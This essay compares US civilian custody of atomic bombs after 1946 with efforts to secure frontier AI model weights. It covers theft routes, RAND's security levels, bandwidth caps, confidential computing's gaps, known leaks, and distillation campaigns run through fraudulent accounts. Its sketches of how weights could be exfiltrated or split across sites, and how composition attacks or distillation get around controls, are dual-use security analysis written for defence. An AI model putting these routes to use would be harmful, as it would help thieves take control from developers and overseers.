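# Why physical custody models transfer poorly to control over frontier AI

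## Atomic custody after 1946 and the parts of a frontier AI model

Custody of a weapon is the responsibility for physically holding and guarding it. From 1947, custody of US atomic bombs belonged to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), rather than to the armed forces that would have had to drop them. Holding the bombs was one of the main ways civilian officials kept control of a new and destructive technology. It is therefore an obvious precedent for how a government might control frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time.

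The precedent transfers poorly, mostly because of what the government would be holding. An atomic bomb in 1947 was a five-ton machine with a few kilograms of scarce metal at its centre, and the United States had about a dozen of them. A frontier model is a set of computer files, which its developer runs on large numbers of chips for paying customers. This section describes what the AEC achieved by keeping bombs in its own vaults and which part of a model, if any, could be kept in one.

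### What Congress gave the AEC

The Army ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The first bill to create a successor agency, the May-Johnson bill of October 1945, would have let serving officers sit on the agency's board and fill its top two executive posts. Many of the project's scientists objected. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the physicist Leo Szilard and others went to Washington to protest when the bill's sponsor allowed only one day of hearings, much of the public sided with them, and President Harry Truman withdrew his support. Congress passed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon that put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge of the agency. Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, and the AEC took over from the Army at the start of 1947.

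The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* required the President to transfer to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) all atomic weapons and their parts, along with the plants, technical information and fissile material (uranium or plutonium able to sustain the chain reaction in a bomb). The AEC could research military uses of atomic energy, but it could manufacture bombs only with the President's express consent, given at least once a year. It was illegal for anyone else to make or acquire an atomic weapon without the AEC's authorisation. The military kept some influence through a Military Liaison Committee, which the AEC had to consult and keep informed. If the committee thought an AEC decision harmed the armed services, it could appeal to the Secretary of War or of the Navy, either of whom could take the matter to the President.

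The President could also undo civilian custody by ordering the AEC to give the military bombs or fissile material for whatever purpose he thought the country's defence required. He did not have to go back to Congress, and every later transfer to the military was made under a presidential order.

The Act's section on military applications does not contain the word "custody". The AEC held the weapons because the Act, and an executive order that carried it out, had transferred them to the commission. The fullest official account of what followed is *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a once-secret study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). According to that study, when an admiral on the Liaison Committee raised the question of custody in November 1947, the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, relied on the executive order and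 replied that only the President could change the arrangement.

Custody under the 1946 Act means physical access, which is separate from both ownership and authority to use the weapons. The AEC owned all fissile material in the country but could let a laboratory hold some of it without giving up title. The Act contains nothing about use, as the historian Alex Wellerstein points out in The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, although people often cite it as the legal basis for the President's power to launch a nuclear attack. Later practice supports his reading, since the military eventually held nearly every weapon in the stockpile and still could not use one without authority from the President.

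### The bomb and its core

The weapon in those first vaults was the Fat Man, the plutonium bomb design that the United States had used on Nagasaki. *The Sandia Pioneers* (Abrahamson, 2002) describes how awkward it was. It weighed more than 10,000 pounds, measured over ten feet long, and came in hundreds of parts. Most were fairly ordinary, including blocks of conventional explosive, batteries of the kind used in pre-war cars, and radar altimeters adapted from a device for fighter planes. The plutonium core weighed 13.6 pounds (6.19 kilograms), according to the White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Special Mission 16* (2024), which is a little over a thousandth of the bomb's total weight.

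The explosive blocks surrounded the plutonium core and squeezed it so that it could sustain the chain reaction. Without the core, the Fat Man was only a large conventional bomb. In an exercise in November 1947, an Army team flew the parts of six bombs from New Mexico to Utah by a roundabout route and assembled them there. The Air Force dropped one of them, without a core, on a test range in California. Observers saw a puff of white smoke at the right height, which meant that the rest of the bomb had worked.

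Crews could not leave the core in the bomb for long. Plutonium gives off heat as it decays, and within hours the heat would have softened the explosive around it, so the designers included a trap door through which a crew could insert the core late in assembly and take it out again. The batteries took 24 hours to charge and needed recharging after three days. The initiator, a walnut-sized source of neutrons at the centre, started the chain reaction. Its polonium lost half its strength in about four months, so technicians had to take the core apart periodically to check it. The stockpile was therefore a store of components, with the nuclear ones kept separately, and whoever held the cores could let the other parts go almost anywhere.

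Abrahamson puts the number of bomb cores in 1946 at fewer than a dozen. On 3 April 1947 the AEC gave Truman a briefing on the stockpile that shocked him. The written report left the number of weapons blank, and Lilienthal told him aloud that there were about 13. None of the bombs was assembled, and no competent teams were available to assemble them.

### What holding the bombs achieved

In May 1948 the Liaison Committee, which was pressing for the military to take over the stockpile, gave the AEC a definition of custody as six responsibilities. The first two were "accountability of weapons and components both nuclear and non-nuclear" and "physical protection of weapons and components in storage". The other four were inspection, repair within the custodian's capabilities, and making weapons available for training combat personnel and to scientists who wanted to study and improve them. Although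 the definition came from the side that wanted custody, it is still useful because it limits custody to the daily work of keeping weapons, leaving out ownership and the decision to use them.

Judging by how the arrangement worked, civilians' physical custody of the weapons mattered for five reasons: it kept others away from the weapons, let the government know where they were, delayed their use, kept their upkeep with people who understood them, and separated the holder from the user. Neither the Act nor the committee's definition sets out these reasons in full.

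Exclusion is the most obvious of these. While a core sat in an AEC vault, nobody else had it. The United States later defined custody of its weapons at allied bases in Europe as enough control over access that "it would take an act of force" to get at a weapon without authorisation.

Because it had custody, the government also knew how many weapons it had and where they were. There were so few cores at so few sites that counting the cores in the vaults gave a nearly complete account of what the country could do with atomic weapons, and Lilienthal could report it to the President as a single number.

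The handover caused delay because the Air Force could not drop a bomb until the AEC released it, and the AEC would do so only on the President's order. In 1953 the AEC estimated that the order would take twelve minutes to reach a storage site, which the Defense Department thought optimistic. Under the procedure in force from 1960, the military commander at a site had to give the AEC custodian a signed certificate with a code word that the AEC had sent to its custodians. Some of the delay in the early years came from charging batteries and assembling Fat Man bombs, which would have taken time no matter who held the weapons. As weapons became quicker to ready, the handover accounted for a larger share of the wait, and military planners found it harder to accept.

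The AEC at first had a strong case for keeping custody of the weapons on grounds of upkeep. Its laboratories had designed the bombs, its scientists doubted that soldiers could maintain them, and inspecting stored weapons could help improve designs. When Truman refused to transfer the stockpile in July 1948, he cited the close relation between custody and weapons research as one of his reasons. But the case weakened within about two years. By 1950, at a storage site called Baker, eleven AEC employees worked beside roughly 500 military personnel, who carried out the inspection and maintenance under AEC supervision. According to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), the AEC did not have the staff to do this work without them and had no other plan.

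The arrangement's political element was that the holder of the bombs was not their user. The AEC had the bombs and the Air Force had the aircraft and crews, so neither could carry out an attack alone. Truman said publicly in July 1948 that he regarded custody as a proper function of the civil authorities. Senior officers saw the division between holder and user as a defect, and General Kenneth Nichols warned in a memorandum of the confusion that follows when a single function is "controlled by two masters". About 200 of the soldiers at Site Baker were security personnel, and the eleven civilians there could not have stopped them from taking the bombs. The vault helped, but the separation also depended heavily on law and on the soldiers' habit of accepting that the weapons were not theirs to take.

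Most of these jobs depend on keeping anyone else from having the weapons. A count of 13 bombs is much less useful if somebody else has a fourteenth, and a handover delays only a user who does not already have a weapon.

Civilian custody ended gradually. In the summer of 1950, as war began in Korea, Truman let the military take the non-nuclear parts of some bombs to Britain and Guam while the AEC kept the nuclear components at home. In April 1951 he released nuclear components for the first time, enough for nine weapons. A government summary that Belk forwarded in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961) quotes Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman at the time, who saw this as the end of the agency's civilian responsibility for part of the war reserve. President Dwight Eisenhower released more components in 1953. From 1955 he kept the largest weapons, those above 600 kilotons, in AEC custody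 even aboard warships, and the AEC posted civilian custodians to the ships until this proved impractical. It then designated the ships' commanding officers as its custodians, which left its custody of those weapons largely nominal. In fiscal 1958 the military held more weapons than the AEC for the first time, 4,017 to 3,385, and by fiscal 1960–61 the AEC held less than 10% of the stockpile. In 1966 the AEC concluded that keeping the last few per cent served no practical purpose and that giving them up would save 36 posts and $293,000 a year. President Lyndon Johnson ordered the final transfer in February 1967, and the two agencies signed the agreement in March. By then the government had other controls, including permissive action links, which are coded locks that prevent anyone without the code from arming a weapon.

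### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program made up of layers of simple processing units with a very large number of connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the developer runs examples through the network, and whenever an output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The model's ability to translate a sentence or fix a bug comes from these adjustments, not from rules written by an engineer, and is stored in the weights.

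The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development in stages. Developers first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. They then pre-train a neural network on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This computing power, known as compute, is mostly located in data centres. Some developers own the chips they train on and others rent them, so even at this stage a model's developer may not own the machines. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

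Pre-training yields a base model with broad knowledge, which the developer then refines in post-training. This may mean further training on chosen examples, such as a large set of radiological images, or reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training needs less compute than pre-training but much more human labour. In the year or so before the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared, capability gains came increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from making models larger.

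The developer ends up with a set of files containing the weights, which are enough to run the model with suitable software and chips. The weights are the closest counterpart to the plutonium core, since most of the expense goes into producing them and the rest of the apparatus is of little use without them. One difference that matters to a custodian is that a core stayed much the same between inspections, apart from its decaying initiator, whereas developers often keep fine-tuning a model after release. The weights in use in the autumn may therefore differ from those released in the spring.

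### How users reach it

Running a trained model to produce outputs, which is called inference, also takes compute. It happens every time somebody asks a chatbot to plan a trip. "Reasoning" systems, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, need more compute for inference.

To offer a model to the public, the developer loads the weights onto chips in data centres and connects them to other software. The finished product might include a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests or answers. ChatGPT is one such product, and GPT-5 is one of the models that OpenAI has run inside it. People use the product through a website or app. Other companies usually connect their own software, such as a customer-service bot, to the model through an application programming interface (API). The NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, explains that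 in both cases users send inputs and receive outputs but cannot access the weights.

The Air Force had to have a bomb before it could use it, so the AEC could prevent use by keeping the vault shut. But many people can use an AI model through an API at the same time while the weights stay with the developer, so guarding the weights against removal does not prevent use.

Some developers publish their weights instead. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it on their own or rented machines, and retrain it for other purposes, including to remove its safeguards. The developer can no longer see what people do with the model or take it back. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

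Even when a model's weights stay private, a developer can reproduce some of its abilities by training another model, usually a smaller one, on its outputs. This is called distillation, and researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. Distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to learn from, but it can be a cheap way to close part of the gap.

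The developer of a closed model usually holds the weights and also decides who may use them and for what. If it owns or rents enough chips, it can also run the model itself, whereas the AEC had custody of bombs but no aircraft to drop them. Companies run some of their systems internally, for their own staff, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know particularly little about these.

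## Copying and stealing model weights

A plutonium core is a rival good, meaning that one holder's possession denies it to others, so custody of a core excluded everyone else. Model weights are not rival, because a developer and a foreign intelligence service can hold equally good copies of the same model at the same time. A government that took possession of a model's weights would not learn from doing so whether anyone else had them.

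### What a theft leaves behind

If a thief had taken a core in 1947, inspectors would have noticed at the next inspection that it was missing, and the government could have gone looking for it. Getting it back would have undone the theft, because the thief would no longer have had it.

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place and unchanged, so an inspector would find the files in order. Any evidence is in the logs of who opened the files or the records of traffic leaving the network, and a skilled intruder may be able to tamper with those. If the police later seize a drive with the weights on it, they cannot tell from the drive whether the thief made another copy, which would have taken minutes and cost almost nothing.

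Model weights also take up far less physical space than nuclear equipment. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that moving reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across a border is relatively easy to notice. A terabyte of data fits on a memory card smaller than a postage stamp.

Soviet spies obtained the design of Fat Man, the American plutonium bomb, while the Americans still had all their drawings. But the Soviet Union then had to make its own plutonium, which was the scarce part, and it did not test a bomb until August 1949. The scarce part of a frontier model is its weights, which are a file that a spy can copy.

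*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model. Someone who has stolen the weights needs only chips and the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, and may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

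A thief still needs one rival good, chips, to run a stolen model. With a few dozen chips, a thief could run the model for a small team but could not offer it to millions of people. This is partly why so many proposals for governing AI concentrate on hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that regulators cannot control trained models in the same way.

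A developer can keep others from using a model's weights only as long as nobody has copied them. Once one copy is stolen, the developer has lost control of the whole model, however well it guards the copies it has left. Plutonium was different because if the AEC had lost one core, it would still have kept the rest from everybody else.

### Why one model has many copies

Commercial use makes it impractical to keep each model in one place, as a core was kept, though doing so would help. A large model does not fit on one chip, so the developer spreads a complete copy of the weights over a group of chips. Each group can serve only a limited number of users at once. To serve more, the developer loads another complete copy onto another group, usually using several data centres so that the service survives a failure at one of them. Backups add further copies. RAND lists five settings in which a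 developer may have to protect a model: training, research, internal use, the public API, and installations where a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises.

Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026* illustrates how widely one company's models spread. Anthropic served Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, directly and through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. It also offered a separate version of Claude, with extra training for national security work, on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Its users needed at least a Secret clearance and had to work from accredited networks, and Anthropic did not monitor their use. Several of the largest cloud companies therefore already share custody of models they do not own.

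Every extra copy gives a thief another place to try. RAND treats "additional (less secure) copies" of sensitive data as a separate attack route, because an organisation can guard its main store well and still lose the model through a poorly protected copy. It advises centralising the weights on a limited number of systems and monitoring every copy on the network. Business pressures work against this advice. According to the security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic expects protecting weights to get harder partly because it keeps adding compute at providers whose security is uneven.

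### How quickly a copy can leave

Size is the one physical property of a model that helps its defenders, because a larger file takes longer to steal. An illustrative model with one trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, is a one-terabyte file, or eight trillion bits. Copying it out takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, a little over nine days at 10 megabits a second, and about three months at one megabit a second.

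Security staff are unlikely to notice, understand and stop a transfer that takes 13 minutes, but they have a reasonable chance if it takes nine days. Developers can therefore gain a lot by capping the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and Anthropic puts such a cap first in its list of notable controls. A cap also slows an attack that nobody has recognised. If hardware enforces the cap, it slows even an intruder who has defeated all the monitoring software.

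RAND's interviewees argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and little hindrance to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to it. One possible reason is that organizations differ in how much text they need to send out. A 750-word answer is about 4.5 kilobytes, so a 10-megabit connection can carry roughly 280 such answers every second, which is ample for a research group. But a popular service that gave a billion such answers a day would send out 4.5 terabytes of text, more than four times the size of the illustrative model. Any cap high enough for that traffic would also let a thief copy out the weights within hours.

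The developer could divide the service among a hundred sites and cap each site's bandwidth separately. Each site would then need only about four megabits a second, and copying the full file from one site would take about 22 days. But every site holds the same file, so an intruder inside all hundred could take a different hundredth from each and finish in about five hours. This would require using the entire allowance and cutting off the customers, which somebody would notice. An intruder could also shrink the file first by storing the numbers less precisely, though this would make the model somewhat worse.

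The most developed plan for such limits applies mainly to models that a company uses internally. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, proposes "weight enclaves", which are isolated systems, each inside a single building, with a hardware cap on outgoing data. No network would connect the enclaves, and anything too large for the cap would have to travel under guard on encrypted physical media. To reduce outgoing data, staff could send only a model's final answer, without its intermediate reasoning, or combine results inside the enclave before releasing them.

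This is about as close as anyone has come to designing an AEC vault for a model, but it has clear drawbacks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must be sent out, and that training across several sites may become infeasible. Their main use case is a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where they expect more of a model's value to come from internal work than from paying customers.

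### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal weights. They range from guessing passwords and bribing staff to armed break-ins and military takeover. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

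| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and people who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor authentication, ordinary commercial security tools |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists, including skilled individuals and capable groups making a low-priority attempt | Weights kept only on servers, encryption in transit, monitoring of copies |
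| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that make copying hard, approval by more than one person, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four independent layers of security |
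| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers of security |

SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much priority the attacker gives the operation. RAND intends SL4 for the kind of operation that a leading state can carry out more than a hundred times a year, and SL5 for the handful that such a state treats as priorities. Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as comparable to a thousand people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

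RAND defines a system at any of its first four security levels as one that can "likely" stop its attackers, but a system at the highest level, SL5, only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Even its SL5 benchmark exempts models in production from full isolation, because nobody had worked out how to serve customers from a network with no outside connections.

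RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Their views ranged from thinking SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top state's best effort. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. I trust the ranking of attackers more than the lists of measures, because the ranking doesn't depend on predicting what will stop an intelligence agency.

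### What developers can withstand in 2026

Anthropic has been the most explicit of the leading developers about which attackers its security is not meant to stop. Its February 2026 report describes a standard called ASL-3, which covers its stronger models and aims to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The standard does not aim to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, or "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so ASL-3 seems to fall somewhat short of it on that point, although Anthropic has several controls that RAND would recognise, such as requiring a second employee to approve access to weights.

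By August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's second risk report had again put state attackers and sophisticated insiders out of scope, adding that no frontier developer was currently secure against them. Anthropic has some interest in saying that its competitors are no better, but an outside estimate is consistent with its claim. In the talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, the lead of the task force behind the SL5 standard guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The speaker noted that no laboratory states its level publicly.

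The task force aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Its advisers include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, so the timetable is further evidence that neither company has reached SL5 yet.

Competition slows security work down. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Under the 2026 version of its policy, some protections, including one of RAND's security levels, depend on other companies adopting them too, since Anthropic argues that it might otherwise fall behind. Anthropic has kept some more ambitious plans, and *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes its intention to fund "moonshot R&D for security" against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page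 records in April 2026 that the company had launched these projects, but they are still a long way from a working defence.

### Known leaks and thefts

RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The clear case was Meta's LLaMA in March 2023. Meta had given the weights to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted them publicly online. The second was a Mistral model that leaked in January 2024 through an employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks came from copies that the developers had shared deliberately, so neither required breaking into a developer's network.

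In a more recent case, the US start-up Fireworks AI, which hosts other people's models, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. When it began notifying customers the next day, it had found no sign that the intruder had reached their models or datasets. On 24 October, attackers used a breach at one of its cloud suppliers to get into its development machines. On 10 November the company confirmed that intruders had reached some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights, as *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reported from Taiwan. The incident appears to be linked to a fraud in which criminals resell stolen access to AI models, so the weights may not have been the target.

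An incomplete set of weights will not generally run as a working model, and nothing suggests that a frontier model was among those affected. The case is useful because of the route the intruders took. The weights belonged to the customers, but Fireworks held them, and the second intrusion started at a supplier to Fireworks, so even a customer with excellent security could have done little about it.

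An incident at Anthropic shows how access to a model differs from possession of its weights. In April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route had been open for weeks by the time an outsider tipped the company off. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes and that the contractors never reached the weights. Cancelling a key ends this kind of access, but it would not have stopped the contractors from using a copy of the weights.

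None of these cases involves a state stealing a current frontier model, the threat that SL4 and SL5 are meant to counter, but this is only weak evidence that it has not happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND notes that most such intruders stay in a network for years before anyone finds them. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, would class the unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. This classification could make more thefts public, but only those the developer has noticed.

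### What confidential computing protects

Developers can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but chips have to work on decrypted weights when the model runs. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can then read the weights from memory. On a rented server, this may include the cloud company's administrators.

Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The chip sets aside a protected area of memory that the rest of the machine cannot read, even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. Before the weights arrive, the chip signs a statement of its identity and the code it is running, a step known as attestation. The developer's system checks the statement and releases the decryption key only if both match what it expects. The weights then travel encrypted and are decrypted only inside the protected area.

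When confidential computing works, an encrypted copy of the weights on somebody else's server is useless without the key, so a developer can worry less about the number of copies and more about protecting the key. The key is also data that a thief could copy, but it is short enough to keep inside dedicated hardware, and several parties could each hold part of it. RAND's experts disagreed about much else but overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step. In mid-2024 they considered it feasible in the near term but not ready for production.

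The technology still had important gaps when Thiergart and colleagues reviewed it in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips rely on a protected environment in the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code, so an attacker who breaks that environment may get the weights even if the AI chip itself is secure. Vendors also exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to withstand. That is a serious omission for custody, because whoever has the machine is best placed to open it and probe its circuits.

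Current systems also do not prevent what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks, in which someone combines individually authorised operations to extract the weights. One proposed remedy, a 2024 design called Ascend-CC, removes the developer's need to trust the main processor and checks both the tasks and their order. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such hardware features take years to develop, so laboratories need to press chip makers for them early.

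Confidential computing does not protect an unencrypted backup in another building, and it cannot stop an employee authorised to handle the key from misusing it. It also does not restrict what customers do with the model's answers, including using them for distillation.

### Whether the weights will leak anyway

Some people with long experience in computing think the effort to secure model weights is misplaced. In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, a reply to RAND, Muffett says he has watched similar attempts at control fail with Unix source code, cryptography, music and films. AT&T owned Unix and licensed the source code to universities under strict terms. Researchers needed the code for their work, so they largely ignored the terms and shared copies. By about 1995 Linux had become a credible free replacement, and Unix later lost most of its importance. Muffett thinks RAND's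 advice is sensible for protecting something like a company's personnel database, but useless for frontier weights. He thinks developers would do better to publish their work and stay ahead by innovating faster.

The history is right, but it does not fit closed models very well. Universities needed the source code to study Unix, and listeners need a device that receives the sound to hear a song. Both products had to reach users in a form they could copy, whereas a customer of a closed model receives only its answers. Linux's developers wrote a replacement for Unix rather than leaking a copy, and the very large models that Muffett describes hobbyists running on $1,500 computers are ones that their makers chose to release. His examples are better evidence that rivals will match a secret product than that thieves will always get it.

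Klyman and Piliero argue that governments can restrict who is able to build the most advanced models, but that once such a model exists, preventing its spread will be "next to impossible" because it is software. They observed in 2024 that many models only one generation behind the frontier were free to download.

That observation can also support the case for security, because if models date quickly, a defender does not have to keep the weights secret forever. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a thief who needs a year to steal a model gets one trained on roughly a quarter of the compute used for the newest systems. A plutonium core stolen in 1947, by contrast, would still contain usable bomb material today. Security that only delayed a thief would have been a failure for the AEC, but it might be good enough for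 a developer trying to protect a lead of a year or so.

The value of a delay depends on the thief. An intruder who stays inside a network for years can take each new model as it appears, so a nine-day transfer is only a small inconvenience. Stretching the transfer to a year would do much more, but it would mean keeping outgoing traffic from the illustrative one-terabyte model below about a quarter of a megabit a second. The incentive to steal weights may also grow as developers get better at closing off other routes. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says in its August report that stricter checks on customers and defences against distillation make it more expensive to use a model without its safeguards, which makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

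Some dangerous abilities also last longer than a commercial lead. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after better models have replaced it. Delay reduces that risk only to the extent that governments and health services use the time to prepare.

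## Spread of capability without theft

Perfect security for a model's weights would protect only those files. Other developers can reach similar capability without them by training on the model's answers, working out how to train a comparable model themselves, or starting from published weights.

### Training on a model's answers

Distillation starts with a large set of prompts, such as maths problems and programming tasks. A developer sends them to a model stronger than the one it is building and saves the answers. The developer then trains its own model, the student, on the prompts and answers until it responds much as the stronger model, the teacher, would.

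Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, and it became prominent after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' reasoning, which OpenAI normally hides from users.

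The reported scale has since grown much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude models by three Chinese developers, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, another 23 million in those months to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. Better detection may account for some of the increase. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

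The US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI went further that month. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026), they named six companies and said that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The details need some caution because the advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in August and September 2025, among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025.

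Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, rejected Anthropic's earlier accusations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), he said that the whole industry uses distillation. That is true, but it is not a defense against the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

### How much distillation helps

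The best public evidence comes from models with open weights, because outsiders can run the experiment. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the AI research group Epoch AI, compares R1 with student models trained on its answers. A model's parameters are its individual weights, and its "active" parameters are the ones it uses for each piece of text.

| Model | Active parameters | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
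|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of the teacher's ability in maths but little of its ability in science, judging by its GPQA score, since guessing on that test's four-choice questions would score 25%. A distilled model can therefore nearly match its teacher on one test and be far behind on another.

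Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of tasks. That would narrow the gap with the leaders but probably not close it, because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Distillation requires a modest amount of text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

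Distillation also supplies only part of a new model's capability. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled data as mostly a starting point for training. The larger gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A developer has to build and pay for that stage itself.

People who follow the Chinese companies disagree about what would happen if those companies lost access to American models. The Zyphra researcher, whose company also distils, thinks Chinese experts could write equally good training data and that distillation is just much cheaper. In that case, cutting off access would mainly raise costs. But Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* reports that one team tried Chinese data vendors and found the quality too poor to use. If Chinese vendors can't supply good enough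 data, some developers would fall further behind.

The quality of the resulting models is also unclear. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. A distilled model can surpass the original at some tasks if its developer keeps training it.

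### Whether developers can stop it

Developers can ban suspicious accounts, verify customers' identities and show only a summary of a model's reasoning. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to distil the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, its best generally available model, after new safeguards spoiled the results. But Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model, because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

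Restricting who can use a model works better. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. However, a developer that restricts access gives up most of the revenue that a public release would bring. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest the less drastic measure of altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that they learn less. Honest customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers.

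Resellers make it difficult to enforce restrictions on models that are on general sale. They open accounts in bulk and pass on requests from customers in countries that US developers do not serve, and some also sell the transcripts. Writers at the legal site Lawfare expect this market to adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban. Even a ban would leave open-weight models available, and Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best of these are now strong enough to serve as teachers.

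### Training a similar model independently

A developer with no access to a rival's model can still learn from the rival's methods. Researchers talk to each other and change jobs, and companies publish some of what they do. Knowing that something is possible also helps. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months, some of them using several times less compute.

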